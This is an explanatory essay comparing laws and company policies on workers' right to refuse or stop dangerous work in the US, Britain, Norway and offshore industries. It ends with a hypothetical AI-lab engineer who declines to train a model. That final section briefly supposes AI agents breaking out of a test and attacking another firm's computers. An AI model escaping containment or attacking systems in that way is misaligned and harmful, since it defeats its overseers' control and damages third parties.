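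Refusing also never pays financially. Back pay and reinstatement return a worker who wins to roughly where they would have been, while a worker who loses is out of a job. Fear of injury therefore has to outweigh the risk of losing the job. It should for someone ordered onto a collapsing roof, but it may not for someone who thinks there is a one in fifty chance of a serious accident, even though that is still an excellent reason to refuse.

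Delay makes this worse. Deemer and Cornwell waited more than five years for the Supreme Court's ruling, but they still had their jobs and were arguing over reprimands and six hours' pay. Few workers who had lost a job they lived on could wait that long. OSHA warned in its budget request that a large backlog could deter workers from identifying hazards, although a warning in a budget request does not measure the effect.

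Many workers have probably never heard of section 11(c) and are more likely to go by what happened to the last person who refused. The law is also meant to deter some refusals. On balance, though, judging refusals only afterwards probably stops some justified ones, especially by workers with no union and no savings, though how many is unknown.

Workers would face much less risk if the ruling on a refusal came before any punishment. If an employer had to wait for the investigations and appeals to finish, as Erb Transport did not, a worker who turned out to be wrong could return to the job with nothing worse than a decision against them. The delay would burden the employer when the refusal is baseless, which is a good reason to have an inspector who can come the same day.

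## Stopping work offshore and on construction sites in Britain

Section 100 helps employees after an employer has dismissed them, but regulation 8 of the *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* applies before anyone refuses work. It requires every employer to have a procedure for serious and imminent danger. The procedure must enable people who face "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" to stop work and go straight to a place of safety. If nobody is there to instruct them, they can act using their own knowledge and whatever equipment they have.

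The procedure must also prevent people from returning to work while the danger remains serious and imminent. The employer can depart from this rule only in exceptional cases, and the procedure must specify those cases and the reasons for them. The foreman who ordered Simpson, the American ironworker, back up the steel in a dangerous wind would have broken any procedure that met this rule.

Regulation 8 does not mention dismissal and contains no belief test. It refers to people "being exposed" to danger, so read literally it covers only real dangers. The worker with the broken pressure gauge was not exposed to one and would have to rely on section 100, which protects employees who make a reasonable mistake. But regulation 8 covers more people, because it applies to all "persons at work" in the business, including contractors' staff. Section 100 covers only employees, although since 2021 section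 44 has protected some other workers from punishment for leaving a serious and imminent danger.

Safety inspectors enforce regulation 8 against the employer, but the regulation does not give a dismissed worker their job back. It may still help the worker indirectly, because a tribunal judges an employee's protective steps partly by the advice available at the time, and a written procedure requiring people to leave is good evidence that leaving a task was appropriate.

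### What Britain changed in the European rules

Regulation 8 and section 100 both come from a European directive, *Council Directive 89/391/EEC of 12 June 1989* (EUR-Lex, 1989). Britain put most of the directive into an earlier version of the Management Regulations in 1992 and the main employment protections into a separate statute, according to Brightmine's *Victimisation on health and safety grounds*.

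| Directive | British rule | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8.3: employers must enable workers to stop in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, and must not ask them to resume while it is still serious and imminent | Regulation 8 | Employers must write any exceptions into the procedure |
| Article 8.4: workers who leave such a danger must not suffer for it | Sections 44 and 100(1)(d) | A reasonable belief is enough, and "unavoidable" became a danger the employee could not reasonably have been expected to avert |
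| Article 8.5: workers who cannot reach their superior must be able to take appropriate steps, and must not suffer for it unless careless or negligent | Sections 44 and 100(1)(e) | The employee need not have tried to reach a superior, and only fairly serious negligence defeats the claim |

The Directive set a minimum, so Parliament could protect workers more generously. The change to Article 8.5 mattered to Oudahar, the chef who refused to mop near exposed wires. He could hardly have argued that he couldn't reach his superior, since his manager gave the order.

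### A collapsing trench

Regulation 8 applies on building sites as it does elsewhere. Suppose a labourer is working in a trench when one wall begins to bulge, and the foreman is away. A procedure that complies with the regulation would work like this:

1. Before the work starts, the employer names enough competent people to run an evacuation.
2. When the wall bulges, the labourer climbs out and goes somewhere safe, without waiting for permission.
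3. As far as practicable, the employer tells everyone exposed to the danger what it is and what is being done to protect them.
4. The employer keeps people out of the trench until the danger has passed.

Regulation 8 sets out no procedure for resolving disagreements. If the foreman comes back and declares the wall sound, the regulation does not require him to investigate with a workers' representative or call an inspector, whereas Ontario's law would. Employers can add such steps to their own procedures, which are often called "worksafe" policies in the rail industry, according to *Serious and Imminent Danger*, a pamphlet from the rail, maritime and transport workers' union RMT.

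The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 also require anyone working under another person's control to report anything they know of on the project that is likely to endanger them or others. The principal contractor, which runs a site with more than one contractor, must consult workers on matters that may affect their health, safety or welfare. Neither duty gives a worker the power to stop the job for everyone.

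The same regulations do halt some work automatically. Nobody may work in an excavation that needs supports or sloped sides unless a competent person has inspected it at the start of the shift, and again after anything that might have weakened it, and is satisfied that work there is safe. Work therefore stops if that person is not satisfied, even if nobody believes that the trench is dangerous. This rule suits hazards that an expert can inspect regularly, but it is less useful for unexpected ones.

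### The electricians at Sandwich

The RMT union tells its members that refusing dangerous work is not industrial action, so it needs no ballot first. That may be right for workers who each leave to escape a danger, but it is risky advice for a group that stays out to press a complaint. The best-known example of such a group is the 240 electricians at the Pfizer plant in Sandwich, Kent.

The men walked out over their trouble with wet protective clothing on 4 April 2000, a cold day when heavy rain flooded much of the marshland near the site. Two delegates had asked the contractor, Balfour Kilpatrick, for time to dry out, and its response did not satisfy them. When the men came back two days later, the company handed them letters of dismissal.

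The 78 men who brought claims initially won under section 100(1)(c), the rule on raising a hazard "by reasonable means". Spicer recounts that reports at the time put the likely settlement at about £3,100 each. The company appealed, arguing that the delegates had already told it about the conditions and that unlawful industrial action could not be a reasonable way of telling it again.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed in *Balfour Kilpatrick Ltd v Acheson* (2003). It accepted that a worker might, in exceptional circumstances, inform an employer by action rather than words. Hanging a warning tag on a machine might be an example. But the electricians' walkout gave the company no new information about the water or the clothing. They meant it to impress on the company how serious the problem was, and the tribunal held that this went beyond informing.

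The men had also relied on section 100(1)(d), which protects employees who leave a serious and imminent danger. It is hard to see wet clothes on a cold day as a danger that lasted two days and that nobody could avert, though they can make people ill. An electrician who refused to handle live cables while standing in water would have had a much better case, because the refusal would have covered only that task and ended once the water was gone.

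The company also argued that it had dismissed the men simply for being absent, and would have dismissed anyone who stayed away for two days. Mr Justice Elias rejected this, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal later drew on his reasoning in Oudahar's case. Elias thought an employer would probably also be liable if it could have found out why workers were absent and chose not to, though he did not have to decide that. An employer who receives a vague message from a frightened worker therefore has good reason to ask what is wrong.

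The decision is also the source of the extra words in section 100(1)(e) that protect an employee who reports a serious and imminent danger "by any appropriate means". The tribunal thought it would be "highly artificial" to make employees worry about the proper route at such a moment, because the priority then is to get the message through quickly. The Directive also expects workers to report such dangers immediately, without fear of reprisal.

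An employee who sees a cable sparking can therefore shout to the nearest manager and still be protected by section 100, even if the safety representative is in the next room. The belief required is the same as for other protective steps. The extra words read into section 100 rest on the duty British courts then had to interpret statutes in line with European directives. Britain has since left the European Union, so a higher court might view them differently.

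Accounts of the final result differ. Spicer reports that the appeal tribunal held that the dismissals were not unfair. A summary on the legal database Casemine, *Balfour Kilpatrick Ltd v. Acheson & Ors (2003)*, suggests that members of one union and non-union workers still won ordinary unfair dismissal claims. In both accounts, section 100(1)(c) did not protect the walkout as such, at least for members of the other union.

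### Offshore representatives after Piper Alpha

Workers on an oil platform can leave a dangerous area but usually cannot leave the workplace, so stopping work matters more than it does onshore. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the British part of the North Sea, killing 167 people. RMT (2023) attributes the legal requirement for elected safety representatives offshore to the disaster.

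That requirement came into force on 18 September 1989, while the judge Lord Cullen was still conducting the public inquiry. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* divide the workforce, including contractors, into groups of three to 40 people. Each group can elect a representative, by secret ballot if more than one candidate stands. Representatives can investigate hazards and complaints, inspect equipment and question the installation manager, who runs the platform.

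British offshore representatives have no power under these regulations to order work to stop. The closest provision is regulation 17(4), which applies when two or more of them consider that an activity creates "an imminent risk of serious personal injury". They must raise the matter with the installation manager, who must send a written report to a government inspector as soon as is reasonably practicable. A representative can also write to the inspector directly, by the fastest practicable means. The work can continue in the meantime unless the manager stops it.

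The test is what the representatives "consider", and their view does not have to be reasonable. This is easier to meet than section 100's test, which makes sense because the result is only a report. The requirement for two representatives is a larger obstacle, because one acting alone can raise a hazard with the manager but cannot start the special procedure. *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for its inspectors, acknowledges that smaller crews have made parts of the regulations harder to apply.

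For their first two and a half years, the representatives had these functions but no specific protection against dismissal for carrying them out. Cullen's report, which the government presented to Parliament in November 1990, made 106 recommendations (Hansard, 1990). One was to give the representatives the kind of protection that trade union activity already had. The *Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992*, which Barrell (1992) describes as the result, made it unlawful to dismiss or penalise representatives for performing their functions.

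Parliament repealed the Act on 30 August 1993 and replaced it with wider protection for safety representatives in all industries. That protection is now in section 100(1)(b) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which covers a representative who performs "any functions as such". Ordering work to stop is not one of those functions, so a representative who shut off a pump would probably have to rely on subsection (1)(e). This requires showing that shutting off the pump was an appropriate step and that the representative reasonably believed there was serious and imminent danger. A representative who only reported the pump to the manager would not have to show either.

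Some offshore workers stop jobs, but with their employers' permission. In HSE's *Play your part!*, a booklet for offshore workers, a crew is testing equipment under pressure while other contractors' staff keep walking through its safety barriers. The crew complains to the platform's operator, which fails to stop the other staff. The crew then halts the tests and refuses to resume until it is assured that people will respect the barriers. Its managers and the client back the decision and reward it. The danger was mainly to other people, and the crew could remove it by stopping its own work. Energy Voice reported that, after a storm killed an offshore worker, the head of the industry body Step Change in Safety urged workers to use this kind of "stop work authority" in severe weather.

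People disagree about how well the elected representatives work. A professor writing in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* thought operators would accept workforce involvement only on their own terms. Unions wanted representatives to have union backing, while employers suspected them of using safety to gain power. Inspectors later made 41 visits covering 25 companies and found that most complied with the 1989 regulations, according to SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011). Companies comply by holding the elections and meetings, so this finding does not show that a manager will stop production when two representatives ask.

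### Norway's power to halt

In Norway a single safety representative can halt work if they consider that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it, according to Arbeidstilsynet's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, the labour inspectorate's translation of the statute. The halt can extend only as far as the representative considers necessary, and it lasts until the inspectorate decides whether work may continue. The representative must tell the employer without delay, but is not liable for any loss the halt causes.

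Offshore, the representative asks the person in charge of the operation to stop it. That person can propose other measures, but if the representative does not accept them, the work must stop immediately under *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, a rule of the offshore safety regulator Havtil.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | What that person must think | Result |
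|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 8 | Nobody's, on a literal reading | Nothing, but the danger must be real | The procedure must let people stop and reach safety |
| Section 100(1)(d) and (e) | The employee's | A reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger | Dismissal for leaving or taking appropriate steps is unfair |
| British excavation rule | A competent inspector's | Satisfied that work is safe | Without this, no work in the excavation |
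| British offshore regulation 17(4) | Two representatives' | They consider that there is an imminent risk of serious injury | The manager must report to an inspector |
| Norway's section 6-3 | One representative's | Considers that there is immediate danger that nothing else can avert | Work stops until the regulator decides |

A dispute over helicopters in July 2026 shows how the Norwegian power works. Offshore workers had reported tinnitus, oversensitivity to sound and other problems after flying in the AW189, a helicopter that the oil company Equinor uses to reach its platforms. Equinor had identified the noise problem in November 2025 and modified the aircraft several times. It planned to resume flights on 6 July, but the chief safety representative halted them, citing lasting injuries and seven colleagues known to be on sick leave. On 6 July a chief representative also halted AW189 flights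 to the installations of another company, Vår Energi, according to Havtil (2026).

Equinor asked the regulator to lift the halt, arguing that the noise was well within the legal limits if passengers wore two layers of hearing protection correctly. In its decision, Havtil (2026) explained that the law leaves it to the representative to judge whether there is an immediate danger, so the danger need not objectively exist when the representative halts work. If the employer disagrees, the regulator decides whether the danger objectively exists and whether anything short of a halt could avert it.

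Havtil lifted the halt after considering the modifications, the hearing protection, a new test of whether passengers' earplugs fitted, and Equinor's promise that anyone could choose other transport. Like the uranium workers at Jonesboro, the Norwegian representative had reports of harm, while the employer had measurements within the limits. But the representative did not have to wait years for a ruling or risk paying for the cancelled flights.

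The statute expects representatives to act before anyone has established the facts, so some halts will turn out to be unnecessary, and the regulator's decision to lift this one does not show that the representative abused the power. One dispute is also not evidence of how often representatives halt work for bad reasons. A 2016 study by the Norwegian regulator, summarised in Havtil's *Employee participation*, provides some evidence of a different weakness. It found that companies often involved representatives too late and gave them too little training and time. A representative who hears about a job only after it has started has less chance to solve a problem without halting work.

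Equinor's arrangement for passengers was more generous than any of these rules in that nobody had to judge whether a worker's fear was reasonable. Workers who did not want to fly in the AW189 had to call a support line and talk to the company's safety staff. If they were still worried, they could see a company doctor. Equinor told the regulator that the worker's own wish then decided the matter. This was possible because the company could offer another way to get to work.

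## Company programmes that tell workers to stop when in doubt

Equinor's workers could refuse to fly in the AW189 helicopter without proving that their fear was reasonable, but they could refuse only for themselves. Many companies let any worker stop a job for the whole crew with almost as little justification, often just a doubt about whether the work is safe. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes stop-work policies as common in many high-risk industries. US law requires them on offshore platforms.

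### The American offshore rule

A federal regulation, 30 CFR 250.1930, applies to oil and gas operators on the outer continental shelf, the federally controlled seabed beyond the states' coastal waters. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates safety there, added the section in April 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. BSEE amended other sections of the same subpart in June 2026 but not this one, according to eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*.

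Each operator must have procedures that give all personnel, including contractors' staff, the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal," to stop work or decline a task when "an imminent risk or danger exists". The rule defines this as any condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The definition has no time limit, despite the word "imminent". The worker who stops the job need not be the one at risk, so a crane operator could stop a drilling job at the other end of the platform because it looked likely to spill a lot of oil into the sea.

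A stop then works like this:

1. A worker tells the people doing the job to stop, and they must comply immediately.
2. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way, since dropping everything at once can be dangerous too.
3. The person with "ultimate work authority", who makes the final decisions on the facility, considers whether the danger exists.
4. Work can resume once that person determines that there is no danger, or no longer any. The operator must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

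The rule does not mention what the worker believes. It covers a danger that "exists", but the definition depends on what someone could reasonably expect, and most people would expect trouble from a boiler whose gauge reads far into the red. The worker with the broken pressure gauge is therefore probably covered, though an operator determined to punish him could argue that the rule, read literally, excludes him because no danger existed.

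### Doubt as the threshold

Oil companies' own policies often require less than the legal standard for stopping work. In 2015 the French company TotalEnergies introduced a Stop Card, which authorises its holder to step in if an action or situation "appears to endanger" other people, a facility or the environment. According to TotalEnergies' *The Stop Card*, employees of partner companies can use it too. The holder can start by asking a simple question. The people doing the job then talk it over with their supervisor, and if they can't resolve the problem right away, the work stops until they can. The company says nobody need worry about discipline for using the card, "no matter what the situation". TotalEnergies' *Safety at Work* tells workers to use it "even when in doubt".

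The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, gives workers much the same advice. Its *Stop Work Authority* tells them to "stop and ask questions when in doubt about the safety of any operations". None of this wording requires a serious injury, an immediate danger or a belief that a reasonable person could share. Even the worker who kept away from a sound boiler because of a bad dream could use a Stop Card. Somebody would probably then talk to the worker briefly and point to the normal reading.

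TotalEnergies' promise has no exception for bad faith, so taken literally it would protect someone who stopped a job to get the afternoon off. The company presumably did not mean that, but it may have decided that an exception would frighten honest workers more than it would deter dishonest ones.

The SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California sets a higher threshold for stopping other people's work than for declining one's own. Under its October 2025 procedure, workers can stop a job over conditions that "threaten imminent danger", but they can decline tasks that they "feel pose undue risk" to themselves, their co-workers or the environment.

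| Rule or policy | What the worker needs | What the worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's safety regulation | A reasonable fear of death or serious injury, and four other conditions | Refuse a task |
| US offshore rule | A condition that could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm to people or the environment | Refuse a task or stop the job |
| SLAC | A feeling of undue risk | Refuse a task |
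| SLAC | Conditions that threaten imminent danger | Stop the job |
| API | Doubt | Stop and ask questions |
| TotalEnergies | Doubt | Ask a question or stop the job |

### Why the greater power needs less belief

The thresholds in this table seem reversed. A contractor at a TotalEnergies site can halt the whole crew's work because of a vague worry, but Deemer and Cornwell had to meet five conditions just to stay off the screen themselves.

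Companies can tell workers to stop when in doubt partly because most stops are meant to be short. In 2022 a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers and did $597 million of damage by the company's estimate, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. If pausing a job for a ten-minute check costs $10,000, only one check in about 60,000 would have to prevent a fire like that for the checks to pay for themselves, even without counting the deaths. If each stop meant a shutdown costing $1 million, one in about 600 would have to, so a suspicion too weak to justify a shutdown can still be a very good reason for a check.

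Under the American offshore rule, a worker's concern starts a check, and someone else decides whether to restart the job. An honest mistake therefore only delays the work until the check is done. But this also limits what the worker gains, because the operator designates the person who decides, and the rule does not require that person to call an inspector or show the worker any evidence. In Norway, by contrast, the regulator makes the final decision after a safety representative halts a job.

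A "when in doubt" policy offers little more help to a worker who is still uneasy after the job restarts. He can refuse to do his own part, but then he needs the law's protection, and the law requires more than doubt. The legal standard may also be harder to meet after the stop, because someone has checked the job.

The third explanation is that a company asking its workers to stop when in doubt has agreed to bear the cost of some lost production, presumably because it expects fewer accidents in return. This may also be why the offshore rule, which operators have to obey, sets a higher threshold than TotalEnergies chose for itself. However, if a contractor is working for a fixed price, the delay may come out of the contractor's profit rather than that of the company that wrote the policy.

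Companies may also have a self-interested reason to tell workers to stop when in doubt. The offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility" as well as the authority to stop dangerous work, and TotalEnergies describes intervening as a duty. Havinga and colleagues point out that such policies can let a company hold workers accountable after an accident. A low threshold makes this easier, since almost anyone near an accident will have had some doubt beforehand. The right to refuse doesn't carry this risk, because workers don't have to use it.

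### When a company breaks its promise

Richard Topor worked at an oil refinery in St. Paul Park, Minnesota, where every employee had the authority to call a "safety stop". The company's documents said workers could raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, and mentioned new or nonstandard procedures as possible reasons for a stop. In November 2016 Topor's colleague Michael Rennert had to restart a machine by injecting hydrochloric acid into it from pressurised cylinders. The refinery had recently begun to heat the cylinders with steam but had not updated the written procedure. Rennert had never done the job, so he asked Topor whether it was safe. Neither was sure, and they asked an engineer for written instructions.

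Under the engineer's instructions, no other acid cylinders should be in the same area as the one being heated. That afternoon two supervisors gave the job to Topor, who saw other cylinders close by. One supervisor told him to cover them with insulation blankets. Topor thought this risked an explosion, called for a safety stop and asked for the safety department to review the idea. After an argument the supervisors sent him home. The company suspended him for ten days without pay, gave him a final written warning and later withheld his quarterly bonus.

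Topor got his money back under federal labour law, not because of his employer's promise. In *St. Paul Park Refining Co., LLC v. National Labor Relations Board*, Judge Shepherd (2019) upheld the Board's finding that the company had broken that law. Topor's refusal in the afternoon counted as concerted activity under section 7 because it was a "logical outgrowth" of his talk with Rennert that morning. The company said it had punished him for insubordination, but the judges noted that its explanation kept changing and that its investigation had relied almost entirely on the supervisors. The ruling came two years and eight months after the suspension.

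Topor would have had a harder case if he had noticed the cylinders by himself and spoken to no other worker. He might have argued, as Brown did over truck 244, that he was asserting a right under his union contract, but the contract did not guarantee success. An arbitrator rejected Topor's grievance, in a decision that came too late for the Board to consider. A nonunion worker who acted alone would have had neither a union contract nor the involvement of coworkers to rely on.

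Such a worker might try to enforce the company's policy as a contract. Courts in some American states have enforced clear promises in staff handbooks, and employers often add disclaimers to prevent this. The 2024 *Stop Work Authority* policy of Brunel, a recruitment company that supplies staff to industrial clients, makes compliance with clients' safety rules a condition of employment but says that nothing in the policy is a contract of employment. Staff could therefore lose their jobs for breaking those rules, and the disclaimer would make it hard for them to sue Brunel for breaking its own policy.

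The policy can still be useful as evidence, because an employer will find it awkward to describe a stop as insubordination when it invited the worker, in its own handbook, to call one. A worker who calls a stop has nearly always also made a protected complaint about the hazard.

Offshore, BSEE can cite or fine an operator that fails to follow the rule, or begin proceedings to disqualify it from operating. But the rule does not provide for a punished worker to recover the job or lost wages.

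TotalEnergies can promise not to discipline its contractors' staff, but their own employers can presumably still dismiss them. The US Department of Energy deals with this problem through its contracts at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. Its *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* binds all the contractors on the site and gives every worker the authority to stop work immediately, "regardless of employer". A contractor that punished someone for stopping work would risk a dispute with its customer, which it may fear more than a complaint from one employee.

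Unions can turn a company's promise into a contractual right by negotiating stop-work clauses. United Steelworkers' *Stop Work Authority* (2022) advises members to use the authority in groups, through their union, because employers are much less likely to retaliate against a group than against someone acting alone. The union has an interest in saying so, but Topor's case supports the advice. He won because he had shared his concern with Rennert.

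### How often workers stop

Some workers stop jobs often. Havinga spent three months at a water utility and went out with six crews, ten operators in total, as they repaired burst pipes and leaks. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped or handed back at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. New operators discussed which jobs to give up and saw this as part of learning the work.

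Most of these stops had little to do with danger. Crews lacked the right equipment, needed more people or would not have finished before their shift ended. Sometimes the repair would have cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew considered leaving or decided not to finish as planned, so their figures don't show how often workers invoke a safety policy. The operators did not regard the stops as safety decisions, although handing a job to a better-equipped crew often made it safer.

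An oil company's representative gave a similar account to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. During three months of drilling an offshore well, the company often stopped work because someone was unclear about the task or who was responsible for what, and sometimes because the crew had found a hazard that their first safety analysis missed. The company finished the well without an incident and credited the stops, but it was defending its own record, and one safe well is little evidence that the stops prevented incidents.

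### Two refineries that kept running

The Toledo fire happened on 20 September 2022 at a refinery then owned by BP and Husky. Liquid had overflowed into the refinery's fuel gas system, and workers faced an "alarm flood", in which alarms go off faster than people can deal with them. In response, the refinery released more than 23,000 pounds of naphtha, a flammable liquid, from a pressurised vessel onto the ground. The naphtha formed a vapour cloud, which ignited.

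The CSB concluded that the refinery had failed to shut down or go into "hot circulation", a kind of standby, "through the use of stop work authority or otherwise in time" (Insurance Journal, 2024). Workers facing many alarms may be too busy responding to them to think about stopping, and a "when in doubt" rule is hard to follow when everything is uncertain. Shutting down a refinery also has risks of its own. The CSB's conclusion therefore does not show that anyone was afraid to speak up.

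The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended detailed procedures and regular training on how employees would use "their stop work authority", which suggests that they already had this authority but lacked clear enough instructions. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* presents stop-work authority as only one of the tools that workers need. It also criticises safeguards that should have kept the liquid out of the gas system.

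Workers' reluctance to stop work seems to have been more of a problem at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A fire there on 6 August 2012 endangered 19 workers and sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital, according to the CSB (2015). The CSB found that workers had the authority to stop an operation they thought unsafe, but that surveys showed they were reluctant to use it, according to East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*. The CSB also criticised managers for encouraging units to keep running despite hazardous leaks.

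Chevron disputed the Board's description of its safety culture, citing several of its own surveys in which employees and contractors felt supported and credited the company for its safety culture, according to Insurance Journal (2015). Both sets of surveys could be accurate, because a worker can think the company generally takes safety seriously and still not want to be the person who shuts down a crude oil unit. The question about stopping is more useful here. Chevron's training material *Control of Work* (2022) requires leaders to reinforce the authority to stop work "without personal consequence".

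### What holds workers back

The main study of why workers do not stop is *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018), which used ten focus groups with workers in various jobs in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The researchers concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on the circumstances as well as on the worker's willingness. Focus groups are a good way to find out what makes stopping hard, but they cannot show how often each obstacle prevents a stop. Participants may also misremember their decisions or describe them too favourably.

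Production pressure can affect workers even when no manager applies it. The crews in Havinga's study sometimes kept going partly out of consideration for other people. They were more reluctant to leave a job when customers had no water, or when they had already dug a hole that could hurt a passer-by. Crews at the most remote depot talked most about the extra work that a cancelled job caused, because they were more likely to hear what happened to the job afterwards.

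Rank matters because workers often have to raise their doubts with the person who gave the order. Workers in Weber's focus groups worried about how others would react and whether anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security also made a difference. Contractors' staff are therefore likely to be at a disadvantage, since a site owner can often send them away without formally dismissing anyone. A trade article from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) gives similar reasons for not stopping, including being new to the crew and hearing colleagues say they have always done it this way. Safety+Health magazine mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation.

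A worker may not feel doubt if nobody else looks worried. *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (National Academies, 2018) records a workshop participant's account of an incident on his first day offshore. When his supervisor asked why he had done nothing, he replied that everybody else was just standing around, so he thought that what they were doing was normal. He had no doubts, so lowering the threshold for stopping work from reasonable belief to doubt would not have helped him.

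Experienced people can also find it hard to judge whether a hazard is an imminent danger. Researchers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health interviewed mine safety professionals about workplace inspections. The professionals revealed that they had no systematic method for mineworkers to use in making this judgment (Eiter, Hrica and Willmer, *Imminent danger*). A rule to stop when in doubt avoids that problem, since a worker does not need a method to know that he is unsure.

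### What makes stopping easier

Companies often respond by training workers to be more assertive. Airlines have done this for decades in courses on crew resource management, which, among other things, teach junior staff to question a captain. Havinga and colleagues report that some courses made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises. In an exercise, though, a trainee who speaks up doesn't have to work with an annoyed supervisor the next day. Havinga and colleagues also report that researchers have not found that the courses as a whole improve safety.

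The evidence for written policies is somewhat better. Workers in Weber's focus groups said a policy gave them something to point to when they wanted to stop, and that support from managers and colleagues also helped. At the water utility, however, checklists had little effect. Havinga saw only one lead to a stop, when an operator realised a job was inside a railway corridor and asked for a rail observer. Crews thought nobody could meet some of the other items, so stopping would have left the next crew with the same problem.

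Stopping was easy at the utility mainly because another crew could take over. Operators told the scheduling office what the job needed, and did not have to convince anyone that they were right. They also knew that nobody had punished colleagues who stopped because they were tired. Havinga and colleagues suggest that companies give crews other ways to complete a job and let them arrange these themselves. This fits what the researchers saw, but they studied one organisation and did not measure whether it had fewer accidents as a result.

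The Toledo refinery's new owner took a more formal approach, writing a stop-work procedure with the local union, giving examples of when to consider stopping, and training employees and contractors, according to CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44* (2025). The examples include abnormal situations, which should help workers recognise when to stop, but it is too early to say whether they will. Refinery workers also can't hand the job to another crew or leave it until the next day during an alarm flood. Even at the water utility, the crew carried on when a job was urgent and no replacement was available.

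## What protects AI developers' employees who refuse work now

Few workplace safety laws fit an engineer who trains AI models well, because she works at a desk and the people she might endanger could be anywhere in the world. In a hypothetical case, she works in San Francisco for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the company's AI agents recently broke out of a test and attacked another firm's computers. Her manager asks her to start training a more powerful model and to sign a safety report stating that the company has followed its own safeguards. She honestly and reasonably believes that the training could lead to deaths and that the report is false. She declines both tasks, and the company fires her.

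### A danger that is not at her desk

The federal right to refuse dangerous work probably does not protect an AI developer's employee who refuses to start a training job or sign a report, because it covers only danger to the worker herself and neither task endangers her. Section 11(c) would probably not protect her complaint either, because it concerns the public rather than workplace conditions.

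She could reply that an AI system beyond human control might kill everyone, including her. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). But a danger spread over ten years leaves plenty of time to contact officials, and refusing would not remove her from it, because she would be just as exposed if a colleague started the job instead.

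California's own rule on refusing unsafe work is no easier to use. Workers must show both a breach of safety law and a "real and apparent" hazard, according to Safety+Health's *California bill seeks to strengthen people's right to refuse unsafe work*. The bill it covers would have let workers refuse work on full pay because of "reasonable concerns about health and safety violations".

### Refusing with colleagues

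Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act looks more promising because it does not require the work to be dangerous. But it protects concerted activity, and a refusal by an employee who has no union contract and acts alone probably does not qualify. Talking to colleagues first could change that, as it did for Topor at the Minnesota refinery. Many of them may agree with her, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan.

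Even a group has to show that its protest concerns its own interests as employees. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board did not protect nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for the patients. Engineers who refuse to train a model because it might hurt strangers seem to be in a similar position. They would have a better case if they also objected to something that affected them directly, such as pressure to sign reports they thought were false.

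The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, fire, discipline or responsibly direct other workers. Leading a project does not automatically make someone a supervisor, but a person senior enough to sign a safety report for the company may well be one. Labour law also gives little protection to employees who refuse part of the job while staying at work on full pay. Following OSHA's advice to refuse only the dangerous task could therefore weaken an employee's protection under labour law, although Topor won after refusing a single job.

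### Illegal work in California

An AI developer's employee in California probably has the best chance of protection under section 1102.5(c) of the state's Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. This applies whether the activity endangers the employee, other people or no one.

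Until recently this would have meant little at an AI developer, because few laws governed how a company trained a model. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), signed in September 2025, changed that. It applies to companies that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and avoid materially false statements about those risks, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research institute. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known company above the revenue threshold that SB 53 covers, though others have probably joined it since.

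A large developer violates state law if it breaks its own framework. An engineer can refuse to start a training run if the company has not put in place the safeguards that the framework promises before the run. She can also refuse to sign a safety report that contains an illegal false statement.

But the engineer is protected only if she is right that the work is illegal. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a county employee had won almost $300,000 from a jury, partly for refusing to take part in something he considered illegal. The California Court of Appeal reversed the award. It held that the employee must show that the activity would actually break a law, and that the judge decides whether it would (Oncidi, *Employee Failed To Present Sufficient Evidence At Trial To Support Retaliation Claim*). A reasonable mistake would not protect the engineer, just as it does not protect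 a truck driver who refuses a trip because he has miscounted his permitted hours.

The ban on false statements makes this harder still, because SB 53 exempts some statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A report could be wrong without being illegal, and an engineer who refused to sign it would then have no protection under section 1102.5(c). Her best argument is that the company could hardly call the statement reasonable after she had explained what was wrong with it.

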